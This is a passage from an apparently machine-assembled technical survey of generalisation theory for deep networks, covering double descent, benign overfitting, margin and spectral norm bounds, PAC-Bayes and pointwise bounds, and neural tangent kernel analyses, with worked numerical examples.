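Deep networks can show the same peak. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) illustrates it with ResNet-18 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 with 15% of the labels made wrong, and describes how it arises as either model size or training time increases. According to *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021), Nakkiran and colleagues found the peak strongest with added label noise and weaker with early stopping. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) reports that the peak generally doesn't appear in scaling studies of language models.

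The choice of horizontal axis is also open to dispute. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite work by Alicia Curth and others, who recovered the classical U-shape for several methods, though not for deep networks, by counting effective parameters instead of nominal ones. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) lists antecedents of the peak going back to 1989, and Andrew Gordon Wilson uses this history in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) to argue that generalisation theory needed no rethinking.

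### Benign overfitting in linear regression

The pure-noise example does not show how much of the signal an exact fit loses. With p equally important features, the shortest exact fit keeps on average only a share n/p of the true weight vector, which is 1% in the last row of the table. Fitting noise without losing the signal requires data that vary a lot in a few directions and only a little in very many others.

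Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, made this precise. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances of the data along their principal directions, and let θ* be the best weight vector. Two effective ranks describe the directions after the first k:

r_k = Σ_{i>k} λᵢ / λ_{k+1} and R_k = (Σ_{i>k} λᵢ)² / Σ_{i>k} λᵢ².

If the remaining variances are all equal, both ranks are the number of remaining directions. If they are uneven, both are lower. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k ≥ bn, where b is a constant. If k* is below a fixed fraction of n, then with probability at least 1 − δ the excess risk of the shortest exact fit, compared with θ*, is at most a constant times

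‖θ*‖²λ₁ · max( √(r₀/n), r₀/n, √(ln(1/δ)/n) ) + σ² ln(1/δ) · ( k*/n + n/R_{k*} ),

where σ² measures the label noise. The first term is the distortion of the signal and the second is the damage from fitting noise. Bartlett and colleagues also proved that the expected excess risk is at least a constant times σ²(k*/n + n/R_{k*}), so no better analysis could remove that part. If k* exceeds the fixed fraction of n, the excess risk is at least a constant share of the noise.

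If n = 10,000 and the data have ten directions with variance 1 and a million with variance 0.00001, then r₀ is 20, and r₁₀ and R₁₀ are both a million. If b is at most 100, k* is 10. The noise factor k*/n + n/R_{k*} is 0.001 + 0.01 = 0.011, and √(r₀/n) is 0.045. If there are 10,000 weak directions instead of a million, with the same total variance, no r_k is large enough, because b is greater than 1, and the excess risk stays above a constant share of the noise. Low excess risk in this setting therefore requires many more parameters than examples.

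For a fixed distribution in infinitely many dimensions, the excess risk vanishes only under narrow conditions. If λₖ = k^(−α)(ln(k + 1))^(−β), it vanishes only if α = 1 and β > 1. The conditions are much less restrictive when the dimension is finite but grows faster than n and every direction has a small amount of variance.

The theorem assumes that the data have independent components after rotation and rescaling. Bartlett and colleagues note that this assumption fails even for very wide networks that behave almost like linear models, and they leave the extension to deep networks as an open problem.

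The choice of norm matters too, because different optimisers favour different solutions. In *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, Barzilai and Shamir (2026) extended the positive result to ℓp norms with p > 1, which add up the p-th powers of the weights' sizes. For the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute weights, they found well-behaved data on which, with constant probability, the excess risk grows at least as fast as σ² ln n.

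### Interpolation in few dimensions

Smooth interpolation works much less well on the mango square, which has only two dimensions. The two-cluster kernel avoids the problem because its similarity jumps from 0.5 to 1 when two mangoes coincide. Rakhlin and Zhai (2018), in *Consistency of Interpolation with Laplace Kernels is a High-Dimensional Phenomenon*, studied the shortest interpolating function for the Laplacian kernel in a fixed, odd number of dimensions. With noisy labels, the function's squared error stays above a positive constant however large the sample is, even if the analyst uses the data to choose the kernel's width.

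Their proof treats wide and narrow kernels separately. With a wide kernel the function is smooth, so fitting a noisy label also causes errors in a small region around that example. Each region has a radius of about n^(−1/d), so n of them fill a constant share of the space. With a narrow kernel the function falls back towards zero between examples and misses much of the signal.

*Kernel Interpolation Generalizes Poorly* (Li, Zhang and Lin, 2023) covered many more kernels, in any fixed dimension. For kernels whose eigenvalues fall as a power of their index, under further mild conditions, the expected squared error is at least of order σ²n^(−ε) for every ε > 0, once n is large enough. At ε = 0.01, a hundred times as much data reduces this lower bound by only 4.5%. The required n depends on ε, so the theorem doesn't rule out the error slowly approaching zero. The theorem also applies to very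 wide two-layer ReLU networks with inputs on a sphere, trained until they fit noisy labels.

These results are compatible with the kernel experiments on images, which have hundreds of pixels. Tengyuan Liang and Alexander Rakhlin proved in 2018 that kernel interpolation can generalise when the dimension grows in proportion to n and the data have a suitable structure. A theory of benign interpolation must therefore account for how the inputs are distributed, as the effective ranks do.

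### What the experiments refute

Without regularisers, Inception's generalisation gap on CIFAR-10 was about 14 points with true labels and 90 with random ones. The architecture, the images and the training method were the same. Any valid bound that depends only on these has the same value in both cases, so it must be at least 90 points. This rules out VC dimension, the Rademacher complexity of the whole reachable class and uniform stability as explanations of the 14-point gap.

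The theorems remain true, but the capacity here is too large for them to guarantee a small generalisation gap. Bounds from held-out data are also unaffected. With 10,000 test images, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the risk of the unregularised Inception by 15.5% at δ = 0.05, provided nobody used those images to choose the network.

Bounds that depend on the labels or on the trained model can differ between the two cases, as the margin bound did between the clustered and the random mango labels. The random-label experiment does not settle whether margin bounds for networks, such as those that use the spectral norms of the weight matrices, could also differ.

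The kernel results are a harder test for such bounds, because the norm grew while the test error hardly changed. Zhang and colleagues also found that preprocessing the MNIST images with wavelets raised the norm of the interpolating solution from about 220 to 390 and halved the test error. But the preprocessing also changed the kernel, and the trace bound depends on both the kernel's trace and the norm, so the two norms alone don't show which bound would be lower.

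## Margin bounds for deep networks, 1998–2026

Margin bounds for linear classifiers don't depend on the number of weights, and since the 1990s theorists have tried to prove similar bounds for networks. The random-label experiments don't rule out such bounds, because the bounds depend on the trained weights.

### The size of the weights

In 1998 Peter Bartlett proved a bound for networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units, whose outputs stay between fixed limits. If the absolute values of the weights into each unit add up to at most A, then with d inputs and n examples the risk exceeds a margin-based training error by at most about A³√(ln d / n), ignoring logarithmic factors in A and n. For a given A, the bound doesn't depend on the number of hidden units.

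Rademacher complexity gives a short explanation and a lower power of A. The network's output is A times a weighted average of hidden units or their negatives, and averaging doesn't raise the complexity of a class. Each hidden unit applies a function of slope at most 1 to a linear score, so by contraction the hidden units are no more complex than the linear scores. If the inputs lie between −1 and 1, the complexity of the whole network is at most A²√(2 ln(2d)/n). For 60,000 images of 784 pixels and a margin of 1, the complexity term in the margin bound is 12.5 percentage points with A = 2 and 313 points with A = 10, regardless of the number of hidden units.

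In 2015, Behnam Neyshabur, Ryota Tomioka and Nathan Srebro extended the argument to deeper networks and other norms, including the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Their proof removes one layer at a time, and each layer multiplies the bound by its norm and a factor of 2, so for eight layers the factors of 2 alone come to 256.

Noah Golowich, Alexander Rakhlin and Ohad Shamir later did the peeling inside a logarithm, which replaces 2 to the power L, for L layers, with √L. Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025), in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, give the resulting complexity as

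B √L · ∏‖Aᵢ‖_F / √n,

where Aᵢ is the weight matrix of layer i, ‖Aᵢ‖_F is its Frobenius norm and B is the length of the longest input. The width doesn't appear explicitly, so such bounds are often called size-independent. But the Frobenius norms can still depend heavily on the rank. The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches vectors along its principal directions. If each matrix has r singular values of 1 and the rest are zero, its Frobenius norm is √r, and the number of examples required grows like r to the power L. For r = 10 and eight layers, that is a hundred million.

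### The spectral bound

In *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017) multiplied the spectral norms of the weight matrices instead of their Frobenius norms. The spectral norm of a matrix, ‖A‖_σ, is its largest singular value, so a matrix whose ten singular values are all 1 has a spectral norm of 1 and a Frobenius norm of about 3.2.

The network alternates L weight matrices with L fixed nonlinear functions. Function i must map zero to zero and be ρᵢ-Lipschitz, meaning it never increases the distance between two inputs by more than a factor of ρᵢ. For ReLUs, ρᵢ = 1. The analyst also fixes reference matrices M₁, …, M_L before seeing the data. These can be zero, or the identity for a residual network, whose layers add a correction to their input.

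The spectral complexity of the network is

S = ( ∏ ρᵢ‖Aᵢ‖_σ ) · ( Σ ( ‖Aᵢᵀ − Mᵢᵀ‖₂,₁ / ‖Aᵢ‖_σ )^(2/3) )^(3/2).

The (2,1) norm in the numerator is the sum, over all units in the layer, of the distance between each unit's vector of incoming weights and its reference weights. The product limits how much the network can stretch the distance between two inputs. The second factor corrects for how widely the weights are spread over the layers and units.

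Let ‖X‖ be the square root of the summed squared lengths of the n inputs, which is at most B√n, and let W be the largest width. For i.i.d. examples from any distribution, with probability at least 1 − δ, every such network f and every margin γ > 0 satisfy

R(f) ≤ R̂_γ(f) + Õ( ‖X‖ S ln W / (γn) + √( ln(1/δ)/n ) ).

The symbol Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors. R̂_γ(f) is still the margin error on the training set. The number of classes doesn't appear explicitly.

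For a single linear layer with one output and a reference of zero, S is the length of the weight vector, and the bound matches the linear margin bound up to constants and logarithmic factors. In a deeper network, the correction factor can be large. If all eight layers of a network are orthogonal matrices of width 1,000, every spectral norm is 1 and every (2,1) norm is 1,000, so S is about 22,600. With inputs of length 1, a margin of 1 and 50,000 examples, S/√n is about 100, so the bound is vacuous.

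### From one layer to the whole network

The proof uses covering numbers to bound the Rademacher complexity of the networks. It covers each layer's possible outputs on the training data with a finite set, then combines these covers across layers.

For one layer, the outputs form a matrix XA, where X holds the layer's inputs and A its transposed weights. If the (2,1) norm of A is at most a and ‖X‖ is at most b, XA is a weighted average of simple matrices, each containing one rescaled column of X with a plus or minus sign. There are 2dm of these matrices for d inputs and m outputs. Bernard Maurey's lemma approximates the weighted average by a plain average of k simple matrices, drawn at random according to the weights, and at least one possible draw comes within ab/√k of XA. To reach a distance of ε, k has to be about a²b²/ε². There are at most (2dm)^k possible draws, so the logarithm of the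 covering number is about (a²b²/ε²) ln(2dm).

Replacing the weights of one layer with a nearby member of its cover changes the inputs to the next. If the outputs of layer i − 1 are off by e and the cover adds an error of εᵢ at layer i, the outputs of layer i are off by at most

ρᵢ‖Aᵢ‖_σ e + ρᵢεᵢ.

An early error is multiplied by the Lipschitz constants of all the later layers. With spectral norms of 2 and ReLUs, an error of 0.01 in the first of three layers can reach 0.04 at the output. Each layer therefore gets a share αᵢ of the total error allowed at the output, and the logarithms of the covering numbers add up to a multiple of Σ (bᵢ/sᵢ)²/αᵢ², where bᵢ limits the (2,1) norm and sᵢ the spectral norm. The sum is smallest when αᵢ is proportional to (bᵢ/sᵢ)^(2/3), which gives (Σ (bᵢ/sᵢ)^(2/3))³. This is where the unusual exponents in S come from. The whole network's covering number satisfies

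ln N(ε) ≤ (‖X‖² ln(2W²)/ε²) · ∏ sᵢ²ρᵢ² · ( Σ (bᵢ/sᵢ)^(2/3) )³.

A single cover would give a complexity that shrinks only like n^(−1/4), because a finer cover has a smaller rounding error but many more members. Dudley's entropy integral improves on this by moving from a coarse cover to finer ones and adding the cost of each small correction. It bounds the Rademacher complexity by

4α/√n + (12/n) ∫ √(ln N(ε)) dε,

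where the integral runs from α to √n and the analyst may choose any α > 0. Since √(ln N(ε)) is a constant divided by ε, the integral is that constant times a logarithm. The complexity is then proportional to ‖X‖S/(γn), up to logarithms, once the ramp loss has introduced the factor 1/γ. A union bound over lists of norms and margins fixed in advance extends the result to every trained network.

Bartlett and colleagues also proved that the Rademacher complexity of ReLU networks whose spectral norms multiply to at most r is at least proportional to r. Any upper bound on the complexity of this whole class must therefore grow at least in proportion to r. The lower bound doesn't contain the correction factor, so the second part of S might be improvable. Nong and Ledent (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, object that such lower bounds mostly reflect the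 scale of the scores. Much of that scale has no effect on a loss capped at 1, so the lower bound leaves room for tighter upper bounds on the error.

### AlexNet with true and random labels

Multiplying one layer of a ReLU network by 10 multiplies every score and every margin by 10 but leaves the predictions unchanged. Based on the theorem, Bartlett and colleagues divide each margin by S‖X‖/n to get the normalised margin, which this scaling does not change when the references are zero.

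Bartlett and colleagues tested the spectral bound on AlexNet, trained by stochastic gradient descent without regularisation. On CIFAR-10, the raw margins at the end of training had similar distributions for true and random labels, but the normalised margins were clearly smaller for random labels. Unlike VC dimension, the spectral bound can therefore distinguish the two cases.

Normalised margins were far larger on MNIST with true labels than on CIFAR-10, a harder task. When both datasets had random labels, the margins were slightly smaller on MNIST. During training, the product of spectral norms kept growing after the gap between test and training error had levelled off, but the distribution of normalised margins converged. Weight decay had no visible effect on this distribution.

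The result is less favourable for CIFAR-100, a dataset of images in 100 classes, where the normalised margins were about as small as those for CIFAR-10 with random labels. Bartlett and colleagues note that the test error on CIFAR-100 was also large. But a network can still learn to predict CIFAR-100 labels on new images better than chance, which is impossible with random labels, so a small normalised margin isn't a reliable sign of memorisation. The experiment covers only one architecture, and larger tests of such measures began in 2019. The plots leave out the constants and logarithms, so they compare cases but don't bound any network's error.

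### Why the numbers are so large

Eight layers, each with a spectral norm of 2, multiply the bound by 2⁸ = 256. If each norm is 3, the factor is 3⁸ = 6,561. Unless the margins grow to match, offsetting the factor of 256 takes 65,536 times as many examples, and offsetting the factor of 6,561 takes 43 million times as many.

Margins usually don't grow as fast as the product of spectral norms, because a spectral norm measures the stretch in a layer's most sensitive direction and the data needn't lie there. Suppose the odd layers of an eight-layer network double the first coordinate and the even layers double the second, each leaving the other coordinate unchanged. Every layer has a spectral norm of 2, so the product is 256. But each coordinate doubles only four times, so the network stretches no input by more than a factor of 16. The bound is 16 times larger than it would be with the network's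 true Lipschitz constant. Ledent and colleagues note that in trained networks, too, the product is usually large compared with the measured size of a layer's outputs.

In *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, Li and Xu (2026) computed the margin-normalised spectral measure for fully connected networks with nine hidden layers, trained on MNIST. The table lists the width shared by most of the hidden layers.

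| Width | Gap between test and training error | Spectral measure | VC dimension (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2.05 points | 3.1 × 10¹⁵ | 9.3 × 10⁸ |
| 256 | 1.91 points | 2.1 × 10¹⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁹ |
| 2,048 | 1.60 points | 1.0 × 10¹⁶ | 6.1 × 10⁹ |
| 4,096 | 2.10 points | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ | 2.1 × 10¹⁰ |

Li and Xu compare the spectral measure directly with VC dimension, so dividing it by the number of examples and taking the square root gives a bound on the gap. For the smallest value in the table and 60,000 images, the bound is about 190,000, while the estimate based on VC dimension is 133 for the same network. The spectral measure was also nearly five times larger at width 2,048 than at width 256, although the wider network had the smaller gap.

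### Margins that grow without a regulariser

A margin bound is useful only if training finds networks with large normalised margins. In 2017 Bartlett and colleagues listed as an open problem whether SGD does this for standard networks. The following year, Daniel Soudry and colleagues showed that for linear classifiers on linearly separable training data, gradient descent on the logistic loss converges to the direction of the maximum-margin boundary, even without a penalty on the weights.

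The logistic loss of an example is ln(1 + exp(−m)), where m is its margin. Once every margin is positive, lengthening the weight vector w always lowers the loss, so w grows without limit during training. Each example's contribution to the gradient scales roughly as exp(−m). Suppose one example lies 0.5 from the boundary and another 0.6. When w has length 10, their margins are 5 and 6, and the nearer example contributes 2.7 times as much. When w has length 100, it contributes 22,000 times as much. Eventually only the nearest examples, the support vectors, affect the direction of w.

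The weight vector w converges slowly to the maximum-margin direction because the gradient shrinks as w grows. After t steps, the length of w grows like ln t, and its distance from the maximum-margin direction shrinks like 1/ln t. Halving the distance reached after t steps therefore takes about t² steps in total.

Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li extended the result to homogeneous networks in 2019. In these networks, multiplying all the weights by c multiplies every score by c^L, as in a ReLU network with L layers and no offsets. They divided the smallest training margin by ‖θ‖^L, where θ is the vector of all the weights. They proved that once the training loss is low enough, a smoothed version of this ratio never decreases under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. If the direction of the weights converges, the limit satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum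 of the margin.

A large value of Lyu and Li's ratio guarantees a large margin relative to the product of the spectral norms, because that product is at most ‖θ‖^L divided by L^(L/2). This bound holds because a matrix's spectral norm can't exceed its Frobenius norm and a geometric mean can't exceed an arithmetic mean. The ratio is still different from the normalised margin in the spectral bound, and it doesn't control the correction factor in S.

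The theorems also don't determine how large the margin will be. They apply even when training fits random labels, and the largest achievable margin may then be tiny. For a network, the first-order conditions can hold at a point that doesn't achieve the largest margin. Lyu and Li's result for ordinary gradient descent requires smoother networks than those with ReLUs, and networks with offsets or skip connections often aren't homogeneous. A larger minimum margin doesn't always mean lower test error, as the boosting experiments with arc-gv showed.

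### Noise, rank and sparsity

Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, found a simpler proof of a similar bound. A PAC-Bayes bound charges a model for its distance from a prior, a distribution over models chosen before seeing the data. They add random Gaussian noise to the trained weights. If, with probability at least one half, the noise changes no score by as much as γ/4 on any input, the noisy network's error can stand in for the original's at the cost of some margin. If Uᵢ is the noise in layer i and its spectral norm is at most ‖Aᵢ‖_σ/L, the scores move by at most

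eB · ∏‖Aᵢ‖_σ · Σ ‖Uᵢ‖_σ/‖Aᵢ‖_σ.

This determines how much noise the margin can absorb. More noise makes the trained network harder to distinguish from the prior and so lowers the charge. The resulting complexity is of order

(BL√W/(γ√n)) · ∏‖Aᵢ‖_σ · √( Σ ‖Aᵢ‖_F²/‖Aᵢ‖_σ² ).

Neyshabur and colleagues acknowledge that the final version of the covering bound, which uses the (2,1) norm, is strictly better than their own. They did not compute a non-vacuous value, and they note that PAC-Bayes bounds evaluated numerically for a particular network are much tighter than either formula.

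Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, let the amount of noise vary between weights. A weight that barely affects the scores can take more noise than a sensitive one. Their framework recovers several earlier PAC-Bayes bounds as special cases and can tighten them. The paper has no experiments section, so it doesn't show that any of these bounds is non-vacuous.

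Ledent and colleagues use the observation that training often produces weight matrices of low rank. In a deep network without nonlinearities, weight decay favours low rank. Penalising the squared weights of L layers is equivalent to penalising the singular values of the product of the weight matrices, each raised to the power 2/L. For eight layers the power is ¼, so a singular value of 0.0001 still adds a tenth as much to the penalty as a singular value of 1, and removing it altogether lowers the penalty.

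The proof splits each weight matrix into two parts at a threshold on its singular values. The large singular values form a matrix of low rank, which has few free parameters, and the small ones form a matrix with a small norm. A separate covering argument handles each part. An index p between 0 and 2, chosen for each layer after training, balances the two. At p = 0, the bound depends on the ranks, and the spectral norms enter only through logarithms. At p = 1, the bound grows with the cube root of the product of the spectral norms, so a product of 256 contributes a factor of about 6.3.

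The table compares the leading terms of these bounds for a network with eight layers of width 1,000, where each weight matrix has ten nonzero singular values, all equal. The weights are spread evenly over the units, the inputs have length 1, the margin is 1 and there are 50,000 examples. The table omits constants and logarithms, and any value above 1 is vacuous.

| Bound | Spectral norms of 1 | Spectral norms of 2 |
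|---|---|---|
| Product of Frobenius norms | 126 | 32,400 |
| Spectral complexity | 10.1 | 2,590 |
| PAC-Bayes version | 10.1 | 2,590 |
| Number of weights | 35.8 | 35.8 |
| Rank-sparse, p = 0 | 5.1 | 5.1 |

With the constants from the proof by Neyshabur and colleagues, the PAC-Bayes value in the first column rises from 10.1 to about 3,900.

Nong and Ledent apply the same split to individual weights, separating a few large ones from many small ones. If most weights are exactly zero, the leading term is √(L·s/n), where s is the number of non-zero weights. Neither sparse weights nor low rank always gives the better bound. A diagonal matrix has few non-zero weights but can have full rank, while a rank-one matrix can have no zeros.

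Nong and Ledent trained networks with three convolutional and five fully connected layers on CIFAR-10, using a penalty that pushes weights towards zero. Both this bound and the rank-sparse one were much tighter than a bound that counts all the weights, again ignoring logarithmic terms. They say that their bounds remain vacuous for large, deep networks at realistic scale, and that every uniform-convergence bound without a data-dependent prior has this limitation. With eight layers and 50,000 examples, the formula's leading term is below 1 only if the network has fewer than 6,250 non-zero weights, and falls to 10 percentage points at about 62.

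Two-layer networks are an exception. In 2022 work cited by Ledent and colleagues, Felix Biggs and Benjamin Guedj obtained non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bounds for them in several cases, with a complexity based on Frobenius norms and no extra factor for the width. The bounds replace the training error with an average over random networks and cover only two smooth activation functions.

### The pointwise bounds of 2026

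Li and Xu assign a separate complexity to each trained network instead of one to a whole class. They fix a prior π over networks in advance. The pointwise dimension of a network f at scale ε is ln(1/π(ball)), where the ball contains all networks that behave within ε of f. If networks that behave almost like f have a prior probability of one in a million, the dimension is 13.8. Up to a constant and a small confidence term, the generalisation gap is at most

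ε + √( dimension / n ),

and the analyst can use whichever ε makes this smallest. For ε = 0.01 and 50,000 examples, the expression comes to 2.7 percentage points.

The difficulty is to find a single prior that gives enough probability to the neighbourhood of every network that training might produce. For fully connected networks, Li and Xu build one in stages. For each layer, the prior first picks a number of directions, then a subspace with that many dimensions, and finally weights within the subspace. The resulting measure, which they call the Riemannian dimension, is roughly

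Σ (dᵢ + dᵢ₋₁) · d_eff,ᵢ,

where dᵢ is the width of layer i and d_eff,ᵢ is the effective number of directions that the layer's inputs occupy. The norms of later layers affect it mainly through logarithms, so a product of 256 contributes a factor of about ln 256 = 5.5 when the inputs occupy few directions.

In the MNIST network of width 4,096, the inputs to each of the last six layers occupied at most 22 of 4,096 directions. Compression was weaker in the first three layers, which account for most of the total. The Riemannian dimension fell from 64 million at width 64 to 48 million at width 4,096, while the number of weights grew nineteenfold. For residual networks trained on CIFAR-10, it fell from 8.8 million with 20 layers to 2.6 million with 110, although it rose slightly at 32 layers. Over the same range, the gap fell from 7.5 to 5.8 points.

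These values all give vacuous bounds. For the 110-layer network, the square root of (2.6 million / 50,000) is about 7.2, before any constants. For the MNIST network of width 4,096, with 60,000 images, the corresponding value is about 28.

The computed values also aren't certified. Li and Xu prove one version of their bound without special conditions, but it depends on how the features vary over the unknown distribution D. The version that uses only the training sample assumes, for every network at once, that directions that look negligible in the sample are also negligible under D. Li and Xu leave open how to verify this, and suggest splitting the sample as another way to deal with the unknown feature distribution. Their experiments also replace the local Lipschitz constants with products of spectral norms, which aren't guaranteed to bound those constants over the whole range of weights the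 proof requires. The figures for residual networks go beyond the theorems, which cover fully connected networks.

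## Deep networks treated as kernel machines, 2018–2026

A network's output is nearly linear in its weights for small enough changes in them. If training moves the weights only a little, the network behaves like a linear model with fixed features, and the kernel bounds apply to it. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) showed in *Neural Tangent Kernel* that this happens in very wide networks and identified the kernel.

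### The tangent kernel

Let f(θ,x) be the output of a network with weights θ on input x. The gradient ∇f(θ,x) lists how fast that output changes with each weight. The neural tangent kernel is the inner product of the gradients at two inputs,

K(x,x′) = ∇f(θ,x) · ∇f(θ,x′).

If it is large, a training step that raises the output at x also raises the output at x′.

The kernel satisfies Mercer's condition for any network and any weights, because it is an inner product with the gradient as its feature map.

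Take a network with one hidden layer of m ReLUs,

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ aᵣ max(0, wᵣ·x),

where each aᵣ is fixed at +1 or −1 and training changes only the weight vectors wᵣ. The gradient with respect to wᵣ is aᵣx/√m if unit r is active on x, and zero otherwise. The kernel is therefore x·x′ times the share of hidden units that are active on both inputs. With random normal weights, inputs of length 1 and infinitely many units, it becomes

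K(x,x′) = x·x′ (π − arccos(x·x′)) / (2π).

Its value is 1/2 for identical inputs, 1/6 for inputs 60 degrees apart and 0 for inputs at right angles.

### Why a very wide network trains like kernel regression

Let u be the list of the network's outputs on the n training examples and y the list of labels. Under gradient flow on half the summed squared error, the chain rule gives

du/dt = −H(t)(u − y),

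where H(t) is the Gram matrix of the tangent kernel at time t. The equation is exact at any width, but H(t) changes as the weights do.

In a very wide network, H(t) is almost constant. At the start of training, each entry is an average over many independent random units, so it is close to its expected value. During training, the factor 1/√m spreads the change over all the units. If the weights of a network with 10,000 hidden units move a total distance of 1, divided evenly, each unit's weight vector moves only 0.01, although together they can change the output by an amount of order 1. A unit can switch on or off at a given input only if its score at that input started within 0.01 of zero. With standard normal initial weights, the probability of this is about 0.8%.

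With H constant, the part of the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ shrinks like exp(−λt). For a batch of 512 MNIST digits, Jacot and colleagues computed leading eigenvalues of 0.0457 and 0.00108, so the second component takes 42 times as long to fit as the first. They suggest this as a reason to stop training early, since the components with small eigenvalues are often noisier.

If the outputs start at zero, training ends at

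f(x) = k(x)ᵀH⁻¹y,

where k(x) lists the similarities between x and the training examples. This is the function of smallest RKHS norm that fits the labels exactly, so the wide network becomes one of the interpolating kernel machines discussed earlier. A random starting function adds a random term that vanishes on the training examples.

The 2018 proof lets the layers become infinitely wide one after another, covers a finite training time and assumes a smooth nonlinearity. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) proved a version for ReLU networks of finite width trained to convergence. At any given test input, the outputs of the network and the kernel machine differ by at most ε with high probability if the width exceeds a polynomial in the number of examples, the depth and other quantities. The proof also multiplies the network's output by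 a small constant so that it is near zero at the start of training.

### A bound computed from the labels

Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, used the same idea to bound the risk of the network with one hidden layer. They assume inputs of length 1, labels between −1 and 1, small initial weights and a very large width. H is now the infinite-width Gram matrix, and its smallest eigenvalue must be at least some λ₀ > 0. With probability at least 1 − δ over the sample and the initial weights, the risk after enough steps of gradient descent is at most

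√( 2yᵀH⁻¹y / n ) + O( √( ln(n/(λ₀δ)) / n ) ).

The risk can be the classification error, if the labels are +1 and −1, or any loss between 0 and 1 that is zero for a perfect prediction and has slope at most 1. The leading term doesn't depend on the width, and computing it doesn't require training a network.

The proof first shows that gradient descent moves the weights a total distance of at most about B = √(yᵀH⁻¹y). It then shows that the networks within distance B of the starting weights have a Rademacher complexity of about B/√(2n). This is the trace bound for a kernel with K(x,x) = 1/2, and doubling it gives the leading term.

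If the labels are a linear function β·x with ‖β‖ = 1, then yᵀH⁻¹y is at most 9 for every n, and with 10,000 examples the leading term is at most 0.042. For (β·x)² the two limits are 36 and 0.085. The result covers linear functions and even powers but not cubes, because this kernel's power series contains only the first power and even powers of x·x′.

If labels are assigned by coin toss, the average of yᵀH⁻¹y is the trace of H⁻¹. That trace is at least 2n because the trace of H is n/2. When yᵀH⁻¹y equals 2n, the leading term is 200%.

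Arora and colleagues tested the measure on two classes of MNIST and two of CIFAR, with 10,000 training images each and a network of 10,000 hidden units. They replaced a growing share of the training and test labels with random ones. The measure clearly separated true labels from random ones and almost matched the trend in test error as the share grew. True labels lay mostly along the eigenvectors of H with the largest eigenvalues, which add little to yᵀH⁻¹y, while random labels were spread almost evenly across all the eigenvectors. This difference also explains why networks take longer to fit random labels.

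A bound can follow the trend in test error without giving a useful guarantee. If coin tosses replace 10% of the labels, the average of yᵀH⁻¹y is at least 0.38n, and at that value the bound's leading term is 87%, although a rule that ignored the noise could have an error of only 5%. More data doesn't tighten the bound, because the norm grows with n when the labels are noisy, as it does for other interpolating kernel machines.

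The theorem also requires far wider networks than the one in the experiment. The paper's result on training speed needs a width of order n⁷ or more, and for n = 10,000 images, n⁷ is 10²⁸. Yuan Cao and Quanquan Gu extended the bound to deep networks in 2019. *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) gives their bound as order L√(yᵀK⁻¹y/n), where L is the depth and K is the Gram matrix of the deep network's tangent kernel.

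### Predicting the learning curve

A learning curve shows how test error falls as the training set grows. In *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020) derived a formula for the average learning curve of a kernel machine and stated that they were not aiming for a worst-case bound. In *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020) extended the formula to noisy labels.

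Write the target function as Σ aᵢφᵢ in the kernel's eigenfunctions, with eigenvalues λᵢ, and let the label noise have variance σ². On average, the trained function contains a share

Lᵢ = nλᵢ / (nλᵢ + κ)

of component i. For an exact fit, κ is the number that makes the shares add up to n, so n examples can pay for at most n fully learned components. The predicted squared distance from the target, averaged over training samples, is

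( Σ aᵢ²(1 − Lᵢ)² + σ²q ) / (1 − q), where q = (1/n) Σ Lᵢ².

If there are p equal eigenvalues and p is greater than n, every share is n/p and the noise contributes σ²n/(p − n). This is the double-descent peak again, except that the denominator differs by one.

Suppose a kernel has ten eigenvalues of 0.05 and ten thousand of 0.00005, and the training set has 1,000 noiseless examples. κ is 0.455, and the shares are 99.1% for each large component and 9.9% for each small one. A target with an average square of 1 has a predicted squared error of 0.00009 if it lies in the large components and 0.91 if it lies in the small ones. The target in the large components has a squared norm of 20, so the trace bound on its average absolute error is 0.28 before the confidence term, while the formula predicts a typical error of about 0.01.

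Bordelon and colleagues derived the formula by working out how one extra example changes the solution, then replacing the average of a ratio with the ratio of the averages and treating n as continuous. The replica method, a calculation technique from statistical physics, gives the same formula. Strictly, the formula describes a limit in which n goes to infinity.

For inputs spread uniformly over a sphere in d dimensions, the formula predicts that kernels depending only on x·x′ learn in stages, needing about dᵏ/k! examples to start learning the components of degree k. With 784 dimensions, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, that is about 307,000 examples for degree two and 80 million for degree three. Real images vary in far fewer directions, so these figures don't apply to MNIST.

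The predictions closely matched the measured curves. Bordelon and colleagues tested them against networks trained on synthetic data, including a two-layer network with 10,000 hidden units and a four-layer network with 500 per layer, and against a network trained on subsets of 8,000 MNIST images. Canatar and colleagues found close agreement for Gaussian kernels on MNIST and CIFAR-10, including the peak in error when they added label noise. The formula also explains why telling 0s from 1s requires fewer examples than telling 8s from 9s. The kernel's eigenvalues are similar for both tasks, but more of the 0-versus-1 target lies in the leading components.

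For the real images, however, both papers computed the eigenvalues and the target's components from the whole dataset, including the test images and their labels. The agreement is good evidence for the account of how kernel machines generalise, but someone who has only the training sample can't use the calculation as a certificate. The error from an individual training sample can also be higher than the average, and it varies widely when n is small.

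### Where trained networks do better

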